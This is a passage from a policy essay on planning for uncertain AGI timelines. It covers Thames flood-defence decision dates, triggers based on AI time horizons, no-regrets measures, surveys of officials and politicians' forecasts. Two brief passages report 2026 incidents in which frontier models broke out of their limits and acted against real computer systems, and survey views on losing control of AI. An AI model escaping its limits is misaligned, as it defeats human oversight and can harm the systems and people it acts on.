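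A forum post, *Rebooting AI Governance*, proposes using methods of this kind for AI. The obvious obstacle is step 2, because the water agency had a usable model of how rain becomes supply, but nobody has a comparable model of how AGI would change an economy, or how much a testing agency would reduce the risk of a disaster. Even with a good model, a plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures doesn't have a 60% chance of failure, since the analysts choose which futures to include. A ministry can still do much of the work without such a model. If its plan for testing frontier models assumes that companies will hand over their unreleased models, that it can hire fifty specialists and that AGI will come after 2031, officials can ask what happens when each assumption fails, and when two fail together.

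### Decision dates on the Thames

After the North Sea flood of 1953, Britain took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and the defences around it. London will eventually need to replace or improve them, but nobody knows how high the sea will be by then. The Environment Agency's plan for the estuary assumes a rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 and can adapt to as much as 2.7 metres, according to the agency's 2016 review, *Thames Estuary 2100*. Planners call this approach adaptive pathways. They set out several sequences of measures in advance, then choose when to move along one or switch to another as conditions change.

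*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) explains how the planners chose the decision dates. They picked measurable indicators, such as the sea level or the number of times a year the Barrier closes. For each indicator they set a threshold at which the existing defences would no longer be good enough. At 70 closures a year, for example, the Barrier starts to become unreliable, and the response is to raise the walls upriver. They then estimated how long each response would take to plan and build, and counted back that long from the date they expected the indicator to reach its threshold.

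Suppose the sea is 30 centimetres below a threshold and rises one centimetre a year, so it will reach the threshold in 30 years. If new walls take 15 years, the agency has to decide within 15. But if the sea might rise one and a half centimetres a year, it could reach the threshold in 20 years, and the agency should decide within five. Ramsbottom and Reeder recommend the earlier date because it allows for the uncertainty. They also recommend cheap preparations that keep later choices open, such as reserving land and laying foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall.

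In 2023 the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising the upriver defences from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for deciding what should replace the Barrier from 2050 to 2040 (*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). It also found that planning the downriver work would take 10 to 15 years, not five. The deadline for that work is still 2040, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. The lead time was as uncertain as the sea level. The agency had underestimated it by a factor of two or three despite long experience of building walls, and governments have much less experience of setting up an AI testing agency.

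The comparison with AI has limits. The agency reviews its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, which would be far too slow for models that improve within months. But governments depend on AI companies much as the agency depends on other landowners, since it owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences. The head of the estuary's advisory group acknowledged the agency's dependence in an Environment Agency press release.

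### Setting a trigger early enough

A trigger is an observable event or test result, chosen in advance, that sets off a planned response. The water agency's supply gap and the Barrier's 70 closures are both triggers. For AI, a government might use METR's time horizon. Suppose it wants a policy in place by the time the horizon reaches 2,000 hours. The horizon keeps doubling, so preparation has to start at a lower level. To find that level, the government has to estimate how many times the horizon will double while it prepares, then halve 2,000 hours that many times.

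| Lead time of the measure | Start at this horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Start at this horizon if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 1,100 hours | about 610 hours |
| 2 years | about 190 hours | about 17 hours |

The two growth rates give fairly similar triggers when the lead time is six months, but when it is two years, one trigger is more than ten times the other. The best model METR had measured by early March 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so if the horizon doubles every three and a half months, work on the two-year measure should have started by the summer. Even a good indicator helps little with a slow measure, because the right time to start comes long before the danger is visible. Triggers are therefore also much more reliable when lead times are short.

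Triggers also work only if there are warning signs to see. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, 39% of respondents were confident and 39% were sceptical. Respondents also said that no institution has a procedure for acting on a sign that people are losing control of an AI system. In July and August 2026, several frontier models broke out of their limits and acted against real computer systems. Campaigners asked for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, and state attorneys general told the company to keep its records. These steps were reasonable, but they were improvised after the event. A trigger would have specified beforehand which events required action, who had to act and what they had to do.

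The choice of indicator matters too, especially when a company measures its own progress, as Anthropic did in August. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects thresholds based on the computing power used in training to become outdated. He would rather identify the companies to regulate by how much they spend on research and development. Companies track this spending accurately because it is tax-deductible, and if anything have reason to overstate it. It is therefore a good way to decide which companies a law covers, though a poor measure of what their models can do.

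### Measures that pay off on any date

Some measures are worth taking whether AGI comes early, late or never. People in AI policy call them no-regrets measures. Governments can decide to take them without knowing the date, though the uncertainty may affect how quickly they act.

In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, brought about 80 people from government, industry and research to the US Capitol to look for such measures. The participants disagreed about AGI timelines, and some thought the subject too distant or too confused to deserve policymakers' attention yet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) draws several options from the meeting, for discussion and without the participants' endorsement:

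- define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automate research or work alone for long periods, and agree on signs that it is getting there
- give the government its own ability to test models
- rehearse emergencies, including misuse by terrorists and loss of control
- set up trusted channels through which AI companies can report incidents and emerging risks
- create a central office for AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
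- coordinate with allies, particularly those that make parts of the AI supply chain

Most of these measures would be useful even with today's models. For example, a company can have a dangerous incident without having built AGI. The central office is harder to justify on those grounds. If AI progress levelled off, the country would have a new bureaucracy with little to do, and existing agencies would have lost staff to it. Whether the office counts as a no-regrets measure depends on how large it is and how easily Congress could close it.

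In *What if the timelines are correct?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) recommends independent testing of models, better monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, stronger security at AI companies, and investment in chip factories and power plants. The monitoring is cheap and useful in almost any future. Chip factories and power plants cost far more, and some might well lose money if demand for AI fell. Calling a measure "no regrets" is often a judgement about what seems likely, so each item on a list should be checked separately.

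### When such measures are not enough

Clark had long restricted himself to proposals that would help on both short and long timelines, but he worried that powerful AI might come at the end of 2026 or in 2027. In that case, he wrote, the steps on his list would "almost certainly not" be enough. He described three stronger measures that a government or company might regret if the forecast was wrong. Extreme security could make AI laboratories unpleasant places to work and slow them down, which could lead them to abandon it later. Compulsory testing before release would add delay and provoke opposition, as a California bill, SB 1047, had done in 2024. Dramatic public warnings could win over policymakers, but people might ignore the next warning if the danger failed to appear, and a detailed demonstration might inspire someone to do harm.

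For measures like these, the date matters a lot. Suppose one would do 10 units of good if AGI arrives within about five years and 3 units of harm if it does not. It is worth adopting if the chance of arrival by then is above 3 in 13, or about 23%. Ord, who puts that chance at about 20%, should vote against it, while someone who gives AGI a one-in-three chance by the end of 2030 should vote for it. Even if they agreed on how much good and harm the measure would do, they would vote differently, and a no-regrets list would not help them settle the matter.

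Ord would like governments to give early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments now give these dates too little weight. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may do the opposite and neglect projects that take years to produce results. He estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to having an effect. With a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the unfamiliar field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners whom governments want to hire. Ord guesses that when someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after considering them.

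Planning for late dates also means planning for a different world, in which a policy that would have helped if AGI had come soon may do harm. In Forethought's essay, Ord gives the example of American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They may slow China for a few years, but they also encourage it to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had 13 years to do so.

### Whether democratic governments should mostly react

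In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it fairly easily, but they don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Planning for AGI involves both difficulties.

Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, but he is more worried about acting too early. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025, he said that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive" to what the public wants. He also thinks that imposing a guess about the future on millions of people requires more confidence than acting on it oneself. Regulation is hard to undo, and early rules could address the wrong problem. For instance, they might restrict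 openly available models to prevent a rogue AI, when the greater danger turned out to be the power of a few enormous companies, which open models would have limited. Interest groups could also take over a new regulator and use it to protect their jobs.

In terms of the delay formula, Ball is arguing that B may be negative. If a measure could do lasting harm, the government may gain by waiting, and what it learns about how the technology works is worth more than the money it saves. Winter and Bullock give an example that supports him. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made largely obsolete, while its hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better.

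The argument is strongest against detailed rules for future technology, and Ball makes exceptions. He favours acting early on biosecurity, cybersecurity and well-understood threats such as quantum computers that could break today's encryption. He also supports requiring AI companies to publish their safety practices and protecting employees who report dangers. He opposed SB 1047 but responded quickly to new evidence, supporting its successor, SB 53, a year later after the first reasoning models impressed him.

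Ord's reply concerns the other half of Collingridge's problem. He thinks the uncertainty about dates will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, so a government that waits for clarity will have time only for blunt, hurried measures. Winter and Bullock make a similar argument but stay closer to Ball on regulation. They would hold back on restrictive rules for now and spend heavily on the staff, information and legal powers a government would need to regulate well later. They consider almost any amount of money justified, since even a 5% chance of helping with a change as large as the Industrial Revolution would repay the cost many times over. They overstate the case, because the same reasoning would justify almost any proposal, and money can't quickly produce experts who don't exist yet. They admit that preparation might no longer be enough if transformative AI were imminent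 and serious dangers had begun to appear.

Ball, Clark, and Winter and Bullock therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest. They all want governments or outside bodies to learn more about what AI companies are building, which doesn't require knowing when advanced AI will arrive. They disagree mainly about restricting companies, and for that it is crucial how much warning governments get. Reacting works if a government can act faster than the danger develops. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law and set up an agency can react to a problem that grows over a decade, but if AI capabilities double every few months, it will have to decide before it has the evidence Ball wants.

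## What surveys of officials find

Governments are more likely to prepare early if their officials expect AGI soon, but hardly anyone has asked officials what they expect. The 2032 median comes from a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who knew of no earlier public data on how the US national security community sees advanced AI. Two other surveys, one of local elected officials and one of foreign policy experts, covered AI's effects but not when AGI might arrive.

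### Who the national security practitioners were

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, recruited respondents through its professional networks and participants' suggestions. It sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 16 of them in an interview. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and the institute offered each respondent $150.

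Of the 111, 87% were working or had worked for the US government. That group's median service was ten years, and nearly a quarter had served 20 or more. Almost half had worked in the Defense Department, over a third in the State Department, a third in the president's executive office and a fifth in the intelligence agencies. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

They also knew a lot about AI. More than 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs, so the group probably included few officials who had never given AI much thought.

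### When they expect AGI and superintelligence

Respondents forecast when AGI would arrive and when AI would then reach superintelligence. For each milestone, they gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening.

The median best guess was 2032 for AGI and 2038 for the step to superintelligence. The median gap between each respondent's two dates was five years, which need not match the six years between the medians. Twenty respondents said the step to superintelligence would never come.

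Most respondents gave little weight to a late arrival. The median year by which they saw a 90% chance of arrival was 2040, only eight years after the median best guess. Kokotajlo's forecast with a median of 2030 left much more room for a late arrival. His milestone is somewhat harder to reach, but the respondents were probably still overconfident.

Seventeen respondents, about one in seven, also struggled with the format and gave their years in an impossible order, such as a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2030. These answers look more like quick guesses than considered forecasts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept these respondents' best guesses and dropped their early and late years.

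The researchers fitted a lopsided bell curve to each respondent's three years to show the whole group's uncertainty in a single curve. They then picked respondents at random, drew a year from each one's curve and discarded any year before 2026. Bell curves give very little probability to distant years and none to "never", so the combined curve probably understates the chance of a very late date. The researchers use it only to supplement the raw answers.

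News at the time may have influenced the answers. The survey opened just after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and several respondents said their forecasts had shortened in recent months. The survey closed almost four months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so the same people might well give earlier dates now.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the practitioners' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. One of their two comparisons is with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, which is a lower bar than human-level ability in all domains. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which used a stricter definition, gave medians around 2050. Two of the survey's four authors work at that institute. People who follow AI for a living have probably read the published forecasts, so their agreement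 with some of them is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, though it suggests that short timelines have reached people who advise the government.

### Losing control

The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Answers clustered at the high and low ends, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%, so the median represents few respondents well. Part of the disagreement may come from the phrase "outside human control", which could mean one AI agent escaping from a test for a few hours, or a permanent loss of control over the most powerful systems. The first has already happened, in the incidents of July and August 2026.

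Respondents were less worried about mass death. Only 26% put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over ten million people before 2050 at 10% or more. Most put it lower, commonly between 1% and 5%. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. Respondents disagreed about how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, would accept a risk of less than 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more and 24% were too unsure to name a limit.

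They agreed much more about rules. Almost all (96%) said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons makes sense whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2060, so people with very different forecasts can support it.

### What they think of their own institutions

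When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, respondents most often mentioned speed. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another said of colleagues, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." Others said officials were only now starting conversations that specialists had held years earlier, and that planning had not caught up with AI agents.

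Many respondents also said the government lacks technical staff, particularly at senior levels. Without them, officials depend on the companies that sell AI to explain what it can do, and they struggle to tell real capabilities from marketing. Some respondents feared that companies would use this dependence to shape policy for their own profit. Several wanted the government to pay for more research into AI's weaknesses. They also preferred sharing information with companies over a large "Manhattan Project" for AI, which they thought would tie the government even more closely to a few firms.

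Many respondents also said the government can't test AI systems well on its own. Yet respondents overall rated testing and evaluation the most effective protection against catastrophe, ahead of technical safeguards and far ahead of international coordination.

Respondents gave similar answers to a multiple-choice question about defending against AI threats: 59% chose slow response as one of the most significant gaps, 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% chose coordination between government and business. An institution that responds slowly and has no procedure for acting on warnings needs them early. But respondents were evenly divided on whether reliable warnings of AGI would come, and only 5% were very confident that they would.

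These complaints are credible because they come from people who know the institutions from the inside. But the question was about the biggest gap, so respondents had little reason to mention what the community understands well. The researchers used language models to help find the main themes in the written answers, then read the answers themselves to check the result.

The complaints are also hard to reconcile with the forecasts, because a national security community in which half expect AGI by 2032 would not seem to be underestimating the pace of AI. The respondents may be unusual, and their colleagues may expect AGI much later. Or many officials may expect it soon but not say so at work, so that each thinks the others are behind. Nearly all the respondents had worked on AI policy, which makes the first explanation more likely. The verdict that Shanahan and Reiner attribute to the whole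 community is more safely attributed to the part that works on AI.

### Those who think leaders expect too much

Some respondents thought leaders overrate AI. One wrote that leaders overestimate what it can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to build language models into military equipment. Another complained that companies say everything is possible although their models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today". Many thought such models inherently produce errors and fabrications, so people would always have to check the output in detail. One wanted to keep AI out of national security and intelligence decisions altogether.

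Another respondent pointed out that leaders can make both mistakes at once, overrating AI in some areas and underrating it in others. A ministry might buy a system that isn't reliable enough for its work and also fail to prepare for the much better systems that arrive three years later. The first mistake could encourage the second, because officials let down by one system may dismiss warnings about the next.

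The few who rejected AGI and superintelligence as planning concepts distrusted the terms but did not necessarily expect slow progress. A department that took their advice would plan around particular abilities, such as finding software flaws or designing pathogens. It would not need to settle on a date for AGI, but it might be slow to notice if many abilities improved together.

The group as a whole did not want to slow AI down either. On the balance between speed and safety, 38% chose "balanced", 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29% did the same for speed. The difference between the safety and speed groups is about three people out of 111, though the foreword describes the result as a tilt towards caution.

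### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An older survey used a much better sample. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials, drew two random samples. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 524 officials answered, and in 2023, 504 answered the same questions.

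The questions covered AI's effects between 2025 and 2050. Across both survey years, 83% of officials expected more surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. In their own communities, 48% expected fewer jobs and 17% expected more. They were less sure about the national economy, with 38% expecting it to grow because of AI, 24% expecting it to shrink, and 22% saying they didn't know. An official who expected job losses in 2028 would have given the same answer as one who expected them in 2048, so these results can't show whether local officials had short timelines.

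Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in what officials expected AI to do. When they estimated an answer for each "don't know" instead of counting it as neutral, they found that officials were more pessimistic in 2023 about AI's effects on jobs, the economy and democracy. Support for regulation rose clearly in both analyses. Officials may therefore come to support a law quickly without having a much clearer idea of what AI will do.

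The survey also included a small experiment on long-term thinking. Before asking whether AI's overall effect on the United States until 2100 would be good or bad, the researchers reminded a random selection of officials that some children born in their community today might still be alive then. The reminder made no significant difference to the answers, which varied more by survey year. In 2022, 37% of officials had a positive view and 35% a negative one, but in 2023, 22% were positive and 55% negative.

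Of these officials, 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half did not feel well enough informed to make one. The figures are more than three years old, and officials have had a lot of news about AI since then, so the figures are best read as a record of how local government saw AI when the current debate began.

### Foreign policy experts on 2035

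The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank and membership organisation, ran its survey at almost the same time as the practitioners' one, from 30 April to 16 June 2026. It emailed its members and a global network of foreign policy institutes, and received 362 responses, 237 of them complete. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that, of the respondents who gave details about themselves, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 12%, or about 28 people, worked in national government.

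In its questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asked who would be able to build frontier AI in 2035 and how well countries would coordinate their rules, but not how capable the AI would be. CFR defines the frontier as "a moving target, not today's benchmark", so an expert who expects superintelligence by 2035 and one who expects slightly better chatbots could give identical answers.

More than 80% of respondents expected weak coordination between countries. They were split on who would be able to build frontier AI: 46% leaned towards two or three actors and 54% towards dozens, with only one in ten near the middle of the scale. Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps may disagree about whether better AI will keep requiring more computing power, which only a few can afford. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected only two or three actors, compared with 32% of those aged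 65 and over. Governments would plan very differently for the two cases. An agreement between the United States and China could cover the most dangerous systems if only American and Chinese companies can build them, but it would not be enough if dozens of groups can.

Only 5% of the foreign policy experts expected courts, regulators and other domestic institutions to have kept pace with AI by 2035, three years after the practitioners' median date for AGI. They thus share the practitioners' low opinion of institutions, although far fewer of them specialise in AI. Only 39% rated their knowledge of AI's technical side as good or expert, compared with 73% for international relations.

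### How the results changed in the retelling

Few officials will read a 90-page survey report. They are more likely to hear a sentence or two from it, and several of the sentences people repeat are wrong or incomplete.

At the launch of the practitioners' survey, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). However, the median answer was a 33% chance. She also said that over half considered the risk of catastrophe to be at or above the level they could accept. That was true of 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 of all 111 respondents.

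In the survey, 33% thought AI was already making biological weapons easier to develop, and another 37% expected it to do so within two to three years. Only 25 people answered that part of the survey. Another speaker at the launch, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, incorrectly said that 70%, the total for both groups, thought AI was already having this effect.

CFR's short summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, has a similar problem. CFR asked respondents what would follow if each of seven events happened within three years. Over 70% thought a serious accident would lead to more coherent rules, and over 70% thought the same of a binding treaty. In the summary, Brandt and Segal write that over 70% consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change, but CFR never asked which trigger was most likely.

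The press was more careful in at least one case. In *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, a story for the government technology site Nextgov, DiMolfetta (2026) led with officials who see at least a 10% chance of losing control of AI. If anything, the headline understated the finding, since 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher.

### How far the answers can be generalised

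| Survey | Respondents | How the organisers found them | Forecast date for AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security practitioners, 2026 | 111 | Professional networks and personal suggestions | Yes |
| Local elected officials, 2022 and 2023 | 524 and 504 | Random samples | No |
| Foreign policy experts, 2026 | 362 | Emails to CFR members and partner institutes | No |

The survey with the most useful questions therefore has the least representative sample. About 70 of the 111 practitioners gave 2032 or earlier as their best guess for AGI. The share among all 350 people invited would be 20% if none of the other 239 agreed, and 88% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. The people who skipped a long survey about AI were probably less interested in AI than those who finished it. Shanahan and Reiner write that the sample size was meant to keep the group from leaning too far in either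 direction, but a larger sample doesn't correct a lean if the organisers find everyone through the same networks.

The funding is another reason for caution. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey and was a partner in it, campaigns on AI risk. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the report includes results that don't help the campaign, such as the near-even split on speed and safety. The funder probably influenced the choice of topics more than the answers. At the launch, Mauro reports, the funder's national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, called for better cyber defences for small utilities, detailed talks with China and fuller use of the president's existing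 powers, none of which depends on when AGI arrives.

The respondents' profession may also make them pessimistic. *Welcome to 2036* (2026), the Atlantic Council's survey of strategists and foresight experts about the next ten years, found that 40% expect another world war. People who spend their careers on threats may rate most dangers, probably including AI, higher than other officials would.

The published figures also mix serving officials with former ones. A retired general can speak freely but no longer controls a budget, while a serving official may know about classified work and be more careful in an interview. At the launch, Reiner said the sample included former under secretaries, retired generals and former White House directors. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author of the survey, said that many respondents were currently serving. Without separate results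 for the two groups, the published figures don't show whether the people now in office expect AGI around 2032.

Even less is known about what heads of government and cabinet ministers expect. None of the three surveys reports separate results for them, and all the practitioners were based in the United States. Williams said that even security officials had been very hard to reach in the past, and ministers are fewer, busier and easier to identify from anonymous answers. Advisers' forecasts are a poor substitute for ministers' own, since some of the practitioners' sharpest criticism was about how little senior officials know about AI.

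## What leaders say in public about the date

Surveys have included almost no presidents or ministers, but they and their legislatures often discuss AI in speeches, hearings and interviews. Few say when they expect AGI. Those who mention a date usually take it from someone else, and often use it to support a policy that would also make sense if AGI arrived at a different time.

### What members of Congress have said

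The widest search of such statements covers the US Congress. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from 16 January 2026, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements on AI. An older model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they take AGI, how much they worry about AI as a threat to humanity, and how far competition with China shapes their views. The post compared these scores with ratings of how liberal or conservative each member is. The project cost about $300.

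Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The post lists 21 members, about 4% of Congress, as taking AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. AGI scores did not differ obviously by party, but these members' worries did. Six of the ten Republicans were mainly or only concerned about losing a race with China, compared with one of the ten Democrats. The members most worried about a threat to humanity were mostly Democrats.

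The author admits that the scores are noisy. A language model asked to rate the same politician twice may give two different numbers, so the author averaged the possible answers by how likely the model was to give each. If it was 70% likely to answer 90 and 30% likely to answer 30, the recorded score would be 72. Averaging makes the scores steadier, but a fairly high score can then hide real doubt about what a politician meant. The author checked some of the scores and many of the quotes and found few errors, but thought that more detailed scoring instructions might give much more useful results.

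Some names on the list also look doubtful. By its own account, the post includes Representative Jill Tokuda on the basis of very few statements. The list also includes Eric Burlison, who told a meeting in April 2026 that one company's use of AI in its factories was the closest thing to Star Trek he had seen (Carrier Management, 2026). He may well expect AGI, but a model could easily mistake enthusiasm like this for that expectation. The scale also doesn't measure when a member expects AGI to arrive.

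In NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, published around June 2026, the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 senators and representatives by whether they were positive or critical about AI. Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats generally critical. This party split doesn't contradict the January finding, because people who expect AGI soon may either welcome or dread it. The count didn't measure whether members take AGI seriously, so it can't show whether more of them do now than in January.

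### Years, races and tipping points

Politicians who give a date for AGI tend to quote other people's predictions. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page that accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, collects statements by American politicians. One legislator told a hearing that AGI in 10 or 20 years no longer seemed far away, and that the latest prediction given to the committee was one to three years. Another said in the summer of 2025 that some experts expect AGI within a few years while others think it is decades away, and that nobody knows for certain. Campaigners compiled the page and had reason to pick striking statements, so it doesn't show how common such statements are. Even in this selection, the two politicians who gave a range of years were reporting what experts had told them, without making forecasts of their own.

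Politicians also borrow their level of alarm from experts. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that, at a House hearing on China and AI, Tokuda told a witness, Mark Beall, that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats "right now". Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for an AI policy group, was also one of the experts who advised members at a House roundtable in April 2026. Several politicians' statements may therefore come from the same few advisers, which would make them weaker evidence than their number suggests.

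Others convey urgency by talking about a race with China. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes how members of Congress use the race to argue for very different policies:

- Representative Andy Barr, a Republican, wanted more coal production to power data centres.
- Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the country was in an AI arms race while his committee considered a bill that would let the president waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries.
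- Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, wanted to restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China.

None of these arguments depends on when AGI arrives. Senator Ted Cruz was already warning about losing the lead in AI to China in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Nobody has defined what counts as winning, so no date can prove the speaker wrong. Blake Moore, a Republican, worried in January 2026 that the phrase had become commonplace, and asked what strategies went with it. Joe Khawam, a lawyer quoted in the same article, agreed that the competition is real but said politicians use it to "unlock" other policies, which people should judge on their own merits.

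British prime ministers have used similarly open-ended language. *Keir Starmer says the UK is "on the precipice of something truly extraordinary"* (Moore, 2026) reports what he told London Tech Week in June 2026. His successor, Andy Burnham, was much more worried. On 30 November he warned that AI could outpace human control (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026) and urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), calls this urgent. "Precipice", "urgent" and "tipping point" all suggest a need to hurry, but a ministry can't tell from them whether a four-year programme would finish in time.

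In the same appearance, Burnham told parliament that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, according to Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). A leader who responds to an attack doesn't need a forecast and is harder to accuse of believing hype, but he has to wait for something to go wrong first.

Some politicians treat the uncertainty as a reason to act. Representative Ted Lieu, one of the few members of Congress with a computer science degree, opposed a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. He argued that nobody knows what AI will look like in two or three years, so Congress should not stop states from adding stricter rules (Office of Rep. Lieu). His colleague Maxwell Frost doubted that Congress would set sensible limits and said that in ten years "the house is on fire".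 Neither predicted when AGI would arrive. Lieu's two or three years is the more useful timeframe for planning, since it sets a limit on how long a law should go without review.

It is harder to tell what the 151 members without quotes think. Some may have no opinion about AI, some may never have had an occasion to give one, and others may have decided that it is safer to say nothing.

### Von der Leyen's "next year"

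In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen said the EU had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

Von der Leyen used the forecast as one example in an argument about the EU budget. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she complained that the EU commits 90% of its budget in advance and that the flexible part amounts to less than 4%. She wanted a budget that could respond faster to surprises such as floods, heatwaves and new technology. In the sentence after the forecast, she said it was impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. Her argument required only that expectations about AI had changed a lot in five years, which was true whether or not the new date was right.

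The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission what the forecast was based on. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports that after about three months the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four people. Three of them head companies that profit from high expectations of AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The fourth is Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

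On 10 November 2025 more than 70 scientists published a letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement and seek impartial evidence. They wrote that she had relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, whose claims they called marketing driven by profit and ideology, according to the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), which quotes the letter. That passage does not mention Bengio. His presence on the list weakens the charge, but a list with three company heads out of four people is still a poor selection. The scientists also warned that relying on technology executives could undermine the Commission's ability to regulate their companies, The National (2025) reports. Within a week the letter had more than 200 signatures.

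The Irish group then complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used generative AI to prepare its answer without saying so, because a link in the material pointed to an address associated with ChatGPT. If officials did use a chatbot to find supporting sources, they may have put the four names together after the speech to justify it, and the public still doesn't know what persuaded the speechwriter.

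A Commission spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). This position is sensible, and close to what von der Leyen should have said in her speech. But "we expect this to happen" is a prediction, even if "approach" leaves room for argument about what she predicted. At the G7 summit in June 2026 she wrote that AI was "developing exponentially", a phrase that describes a pace but gives no year, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*.

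Her forecast has held up better than her critics expected. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad two months after the speech and four months before the letter. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying the company's new Astra model could be powerful enough to count as AGI. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. In August he still thought it was two to three years away, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Von der Leyen was right if she meant that AI would reason about as well as people on many hard problems. If she meant AGI in Hassabis's sense, her date was too early, though probably closer than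 the old date of 2050.

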